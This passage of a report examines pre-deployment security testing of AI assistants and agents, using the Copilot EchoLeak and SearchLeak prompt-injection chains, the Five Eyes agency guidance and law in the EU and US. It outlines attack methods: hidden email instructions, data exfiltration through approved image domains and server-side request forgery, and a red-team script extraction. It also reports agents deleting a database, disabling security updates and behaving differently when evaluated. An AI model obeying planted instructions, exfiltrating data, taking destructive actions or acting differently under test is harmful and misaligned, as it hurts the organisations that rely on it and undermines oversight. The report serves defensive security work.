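SearchLeak is good evidence that weaknesses can come from combinations. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes it as a chain of three weaknesses, and Playtech's *Vulnerabilitate gravă în Microsoft Copilot* adds that each looked fairly harmless alone. The US standards agency NIST also treats combinations as a separate problem. Its *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* asked for comments on the risks that arise when a model's outputs are combined with the functions of other software. But some flaws are simpler. The one that let Docker Sandboxes send a key to the wrong server was in a single program, and an ordinary code review could have found it.

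A company can't take back stolen information, but it can sometimes undo other damage. It can cancel a stolen key, and Railway recovered the database that PocketOS's agent deleted. Some stolen information also stays sensitive longer than the rest. The merger price loses most of its value once the companies announce the deal, while a list of salaries or medical conditions stays sensitive for years. The argument for testing first is therefore strongest for assistants that read information that stays sensitive for a long time.

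Many customers share Copilot, so a loss could be large, but their number does not show how likely a loss is. No customer is known to have lost data through the published attacks.

Flaws have returned in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The team that discovered EchoLeak got data out of it by email again in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* quotes the team: "As Copilot gains more ways to act, that familiar weakness gains more ways out." There is less evidence for other vendors because few researchers have retested the same product a year later.

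Supporters of testing before deployment also assume, often without saying so, that tests find enough flaws early enough to justify their cost. The EchoLeak attack gives some support for this assumption. Outsiders developed it in about three months without Microsoft's internal documents, so a team inside the company could presumably have done it faster. Some later flaws were also predictable. After EchoLeak, a tester could have checked whether each approved image domain would fetch a URL supplied by an outsider, which would probably have revealed the Bing route before Varonis found it.

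### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies published joint guidance on AI agents, as CISA (2026), one of the two American agencies involved, announced. They belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) sorts the risks into five categories:

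| Category | What goes wrong | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task requires | A purchasing agent can reach finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one of its minor tools can approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Someone sets the agent up insecurely | A support agent checks permissions only when it starts, so it keeps accepting requests from a component that an attacker has since taken over |
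| Behaviour | The agent does something its developers did not expect or want | An agent that has to keep a system running disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | A failure spreads through connected agents and tools | One agent invents an answer and others accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can tell what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment, and their separate logs don't show which one made the error |

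The agencies want developers and vendors to test an agent in a sandbox before it goes into production and to attack it to find loopholes. They recommend basing the tests on realistic threats and repeating them with different tools, models, and levels of autonomy and access. An agent that is safe when it can only read email may not be safe once it can also search the web.

The agencies recommend starting the rollout with limited access and autonomy and extending both gradually. The organisation should keep evaluating the agent and remove access if it fails. The finance manager's company could begin with an assistant that reads an invented mailbox. It could then give 20 employees an assistant that summarises their real mail but can't load outside images or send anything. Later it might let the assistant draft replies, and eventually send some of them after approval.

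However, a pilot with no reported incidents is only weak evidence that the next stage is safe. Few criminals would notice a trial with 20 users, and the victims of a theft like EchoLeak probably wouldn't notice the theft. Pilots are better at revealing mistakes that happen without an attacker, such as salary files that too many people can open. To learn whether attacks would succeed, the company has to carry them out itself at each stage.

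The agencies acknowledge that agents' unpredictability "makes it difficult to assess security risks fully before deployment". They say that current evaluation methods are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reproduce real conditions, which can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They add that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, and that studying components one at a time is not enough.

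They therefore advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), issued in July and revised in September, repeats this advice. Taken literally, the advice rules out much of what companies buy Copilot for. The finance manager's mailbox contains the merger price, so summarising her mail is a sensitive task. The agencies wrote partly for operators of critical infrastructure, for whom such caution is easier to justify. Most other companies will probably ignore the restriction, but it is a sensible rule for the first stage of a rollout.

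### Testing can't prove that an assistant is safe

Testers who get the merger price out of a test mailbox have proved that the assistant can leak it. They learn much less from failing, because even after a few hundred failed attempts, such attacks could still work often enough for a patient attacker to succeed. The testers may also not have thought of the attack that works.

A good test result can also give false confidence. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reviewed how companies and researchers use red-teaming and found little agreement about what it involves. They argue that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". This is a fair criticism of a vendor that announces it has red-teamed a product without saying who attacked what, for how long and with what result. But Feffer and Sinha accept that companies may use the method effectively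 in private, and they offer questions to make future tests more useful.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), by Microsoft's red team, says security work aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. The red team does not claim to prove safety either. The paper compares prompt injection to the buffer overflow, a programming error that let attackers take over many computers in the early 2000s. Developers never eliminated buffer overflows, but several layers of protection made them much harder to exploit. This view is more optimistic than David C's warning that prompt injection may never have a proper remedy, though both sources advise companies to limit the damage and not count on a perfect fix.

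Developers can respond to this objection by restricting the assistant's access whatever the test shows. If the assistant can't load images from outside the company, an attack can't leak data that way, even if the testers never imagined the attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer a useful design assumption, which is that a model that receives untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information it has also received. Testers can then check whether the restrictions work, which is easier than predicting everything the model might do.

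### Products change after the test

A vendor can replace the model, add a tool or alter a filter the day after a test ends. The customer may also change the setup, for example by connecting a new database. After either kind of change, the test result applies only to an earlier version of the product.

Testers should repeat their tests after each change that affects what the assistant reads or does. They also need to change their attacks, as NIST concluded from its agent-hijacking experiments. Repairs need testing too, since they may be incomplete or introduce new risks. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend "break-fix cycles", in which testers and developers take turns attacking and repairing the system until it withstands a wide range of attacks.

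Customers of a hosted service also often don't know when the vendor has changed something. When Copilot began to summarise confidential messages in Sent Items, customers had done nothing to cause it. The vendor therefore has to do most of the retesting, but a customer can automate a simple check, such as the test with labelled messages described earlier, and run it every day. This won't discover a new attack, but it would have revealed the Sent Items fault within a day of its reaching the company.

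Microsoft's red team released PyRIT, a free program that automates some of this testing by generating many variations of attacks, sending them to a system and scoring the responses. Bullwinkel and colleagues still want people to choose the targets and design attacks on the whole system, because automated tools are good at repeating an attack but less good at finding, for example, that a chat program's link preview could leak data.

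### Later repair is cheap, and delay is costly

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, as TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reports, and SearchLeak also required no action from customers. A vendor might reasonably ask why it should delay a product for months to find flaws that it can fix for everyone at once.

This objection would be strong if repairs were immediate and researchers always found the flaws before criminals did, but Microsoft took months to repair EchoLeak and two of the ReLeak flaws, and a central repair can't recover mail stolen in the meantime. A vendor that calls later repair cheap is also counting its own costs. The vendor pays for the test and loses sales during the delay, while most of the loss from a theft falls on the customer. A vendor that considers only its own costs will therefore test too little.

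Delaying deployment has drawbacks, and not only for vendors. Employees lose the time the assistant would have saved them. Some may paste company documents into personal chatbots while they wait, which could be worse than using an imperfect product that the company controls.

A simple calculation shows how a company might weigh these costs. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker would exploit a serious flaw, *q* the chance that a test finds the flaw in time to prevent this, *L* the loss, *C* the cost of the test and *D* the cost of the delay. Testing first is worthwhile on average if

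*p* × *q* × *L* > *C* + *D*

Suppose an assistant is worth $10 a week for each of a company's 2,000 employees. A four-week delay for everyone costs $80,000, and the test costs another $40,000. If *p* is 5 percent and *q* is one half, testing pays only if the loss would exceed $4.8 million. But the company could give the assistant to most employees immediately and withhold it from the 200 who handle mergers, salaries and legal disputes until the test is finished. The delay then costs $8,000, and testing pays if a theft from those 200 would cost more than $1.92 million. The figures are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of *p*, but the example shows that the delay can account for most of the cost of testing, and that a staged rollout avoids most of the delay's cost.

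Organisations can also save time by reusing test results. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, proposes a system for mapping results onto similar uses, so that national security agencies don't repeat the same tests. This should work well for results about a model or a standard feature, but it is riskier for results that depend on permissions, because two departments with the same assistant may have shared their files very differently.

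### Microsoft tested its products, and outsiders still found flaws

Microsoft's record is probably the best evidence against relying on pre-release tests. The company set up its AI red team in 2018, and by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. The team published its lessons in January 2025. According to SiliconANGLE, Aim found EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft that same month.

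The paper describes much of what EchoLeak used. In its introductory example, a scammer attacks a copilot that summarises mail by sending an email with hidden instructions. One of its case studies covers server-side request forgery, the type of flaw that later let Teams and Bing carry data to an attacker. In that study, an outdated component in a video-processing service let a malicious file send requests to internal systems. The red team therefore knew about both main parts of the attack, but the product customers used was still vulnerable to the two combined.

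The paper gives no results for Microsoft 365 Copilot by name, so several explanations are possible. The red team may not have tested the relevant feature, or it may have tested an earlier version. It may also have reported a similar problem that was not fixed, since the team only identifies risks and the product teams make the repairs. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, such as more testing if the feature was not tested, or more authority for the testers if their warning was not acted on.

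The record shows that a large internal team is not enough. But it leaves out much of what the team achieved, because Microsoft seldom announces the flaws it removes before release. The public knows about one of the team's test attacks only because Bullwinkel and colleagues described it, and it was at least as elaborate as EchoLeak. The testers used prompts in a less common language to learn the names of a system's internal functions. They then planted instructions that made the model write a script using those functions, and ran the script to extract a user's private data.

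A vendor is more likely to find flaws before release if it lets outsiders test the product. Outsiders found all the named attacks on Copilot described earlier. They don't share the assumptions of the people who built the product, and they aren't under pressure to meet its release date. Most of them now have to wait until a product is on sale. To bring them in earlier, a vendor would have to give them test accounts with the new features, written permission to attack and a reward that justifies weeks of work. Few people would do that work for $100, Anthropic's reward for a flaw it rated critical.

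Large buyers can insist on running their own tests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the US defence department not to depend on vendor-led evaluations. It recommends that the department run tests suited to its missions, test systems by attacking them before deployment, and continue testing after purchase. A defence department has the money and bargaining power to do this, but most customers don't.

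### Who should test what

The Five Eyes agencies give design advice to developers, and advice on evaluation and red-teaming to both developers and vendors. Vendors and the organisations that run the agents share responsibility for deploying them securely and regularly testing the working system with simulated attacks. This division is reasonable because each party can see and fix different problems.

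| Who | What it should test | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often the model follows planted instructions when attackers adapt and try repeatedly | Which data, tools and safeguards a product will add |
| Product vendor | The complete product, including its filters, sandboxes, approved domains, default permissions and updates | How each customer shares files and which systems it connects |
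| Deploying organisation | Its own permissions, connectors, keys, approval rules and logs | How the model and the vendor's servers work internally |

One company may have two of these roles. Anthropic develops Claude and also sells Claude Code, so it should test both the model and the program around it.

Suppose the finance manager's company connects Copilot to Salesforce, where it keeps its customer records. The company's website has a contact form, and whatever a visitor types appears as a note in a new record. Microsoft knows only that the company has approved a connection to Salesforce. Salesforce can see the notes, but it may not know that an assistant reads them alongside confidential mail. Only the company knows enough to realise that any visitor to its website can now put text before an assistant with access to the merger price.

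To test this, the company could set up a test account with an invented price and submit the form with a harmless instruction, such as adding a made-up word to any summary. It would then use the test account to ask Copilot for a summary of the week's new enquiries. If the made-up word appears, strangers can influence the assistant through the form. The testers can then check whether the invented price can reach a server they control. If it can, the company might exclude the notes field from the connection, which would make little difference to the sales staff.

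The deploying organisation is also the only one that knows who should see what. The agencies give a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox as examples of excessive permissions. A vendor can't tell whether such access is a mistake, because an executive's secretary may need it. The organisation can ask the assistant the same questions from several test accounts, such as an intern's and an analyst's, and see whether salaries or redundancy plans appear in the answers.

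GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that the Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to validate third-party tools and connections before deploying them, and to give an agent more autonomy only as their confidence in it grows.

A firm with ten employees won't have a red team, but someone there could run the contact-form test in an afternoon. Vendors should do most of the expensive testing, because one thorough test of a shared product protects all its customers and only the vendor can fix the flaws found. Vendors could also publish what they tested, how many attempts they made and what has changed since, so that customers could concentrate on their own settings.

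It will still be unclear who is responsible for some flaws. In the dispute over trusted folders, Anthropic and Microsoft argued that a developer who trusts a project accepts the risk. A better rule would hold responsible whoever can detect the danger and act on it. A developer can't tell that a preview page can read the whole disk, but the vendor can test for that before release.

### What the law requires

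The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must give companies that build products on their models enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its developer must also evaluate it, conduct and document adversarial tests, and protect it against attack. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these rules from August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

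These tests cover the model and large-scale dangers. A developer could comply fully without anyone checking which services a mail assistant may load images from. The Act has stricter rules for complete systems in high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, but an assistant that summarises mail would not usually count as high-risk. The EU has postponed those rules to December 2027 and August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

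The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant because it covers the security of software products. CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* says the Act entered into force in December 2024 and will apply in full from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers of covered products will then have to assess the risks, release products without known exploitable flaws and test their security regularly. The independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu confirms that the duty to report certain flaws and incidents began earlier, on 11 September 2026.

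Whether the Act covers cloud assistants depends on how the vendor supplies them. The Commission published guidance in July 2026 that distinguishes software products from services merely provided remotely, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act the fine line between SaaS and digital products* (2026) explains that an application people use entirely over the internet, without installing anything, may fall outside the Act, though NIS2, an EU law on network security, covers such services. The Act does cover remote processing that is essential to a product's core functions.

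A coding agent that developers install on their machines is therefore probably a product, and the Act may also cover the vendor's servers that do part of its work. A chatbot available only on a website looks more like a service. Microsoft 365 Copilot is harder to classify because people use it both in installed programs such as Word and in a browser. Even if the Act covers Copilot, the new reporting duty would not have applied to ReLeak merely because researchers had found the flaws, since the duty concerns severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting.

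The EU's older, more general data protection law requires organisations that handle personal data to have suitable security, including regular tests of their protections where appropriate. This rule is the most likely to already apply to a company that gives an assistant access to its employees' or customers' data, though it includes no method for testing for prompt injection.

The United States has relied on voluntary measures. In January 2026, NIST asked for information on securing agents and said the answers would contribute to voluntary guidelines. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* describes a programme on standards for agents that NIST started in February. One of the programme's three priorities is research on agents' security and identity. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, many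 organisations now let agents share credentials, and a draft NIST paper proposes that they give each agent its own identity. Separate identities would make it easier to restrict one agent's access and to trace what it did.

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published ten practices for handling incidents with advanced agents. The agencies advise organisations to do a structured risk assessment before training, evaluation or deployment, and to start only when their leadership is satisfied with the result. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the document's title refers to "super intelligence" because an executive order now tells federal agencies to use that term for AI. The Five Eyes guidance had appeared five months earlier, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls this document the first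 government effort of its kind.

The document is of limited use for office assistants because it is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents. Its central definition covers only actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. The agencies count a prompt injection as an instruction, so an attack like EchoLeak falls outside the definition. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga criticises this omission and the lack of advice on monitoring the credentials that agents use. He has a business interest, but the gap does affect companies that deploy assistants.

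President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor might examine how a company tests its assistants, but the accord doesn't fill the gap in testing before deployment. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and Microsoft, which sells the most widely studied office assistant, did not sign it.

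Contracts may have more effect than these voluntary documents in the next few years. Pillsbury's *NIST AI agent standards* suggests that NIST's work could influence what buyers require of vendors. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) advises organisations to keep records of how they reduced the risks. A company buying an assistant could ask for the vendor's test results, advance notice of important changes and permission to run its own test attacks. Smaller customers will struggle to negotiate such terms, but they would benefit if large buyers made them standard.
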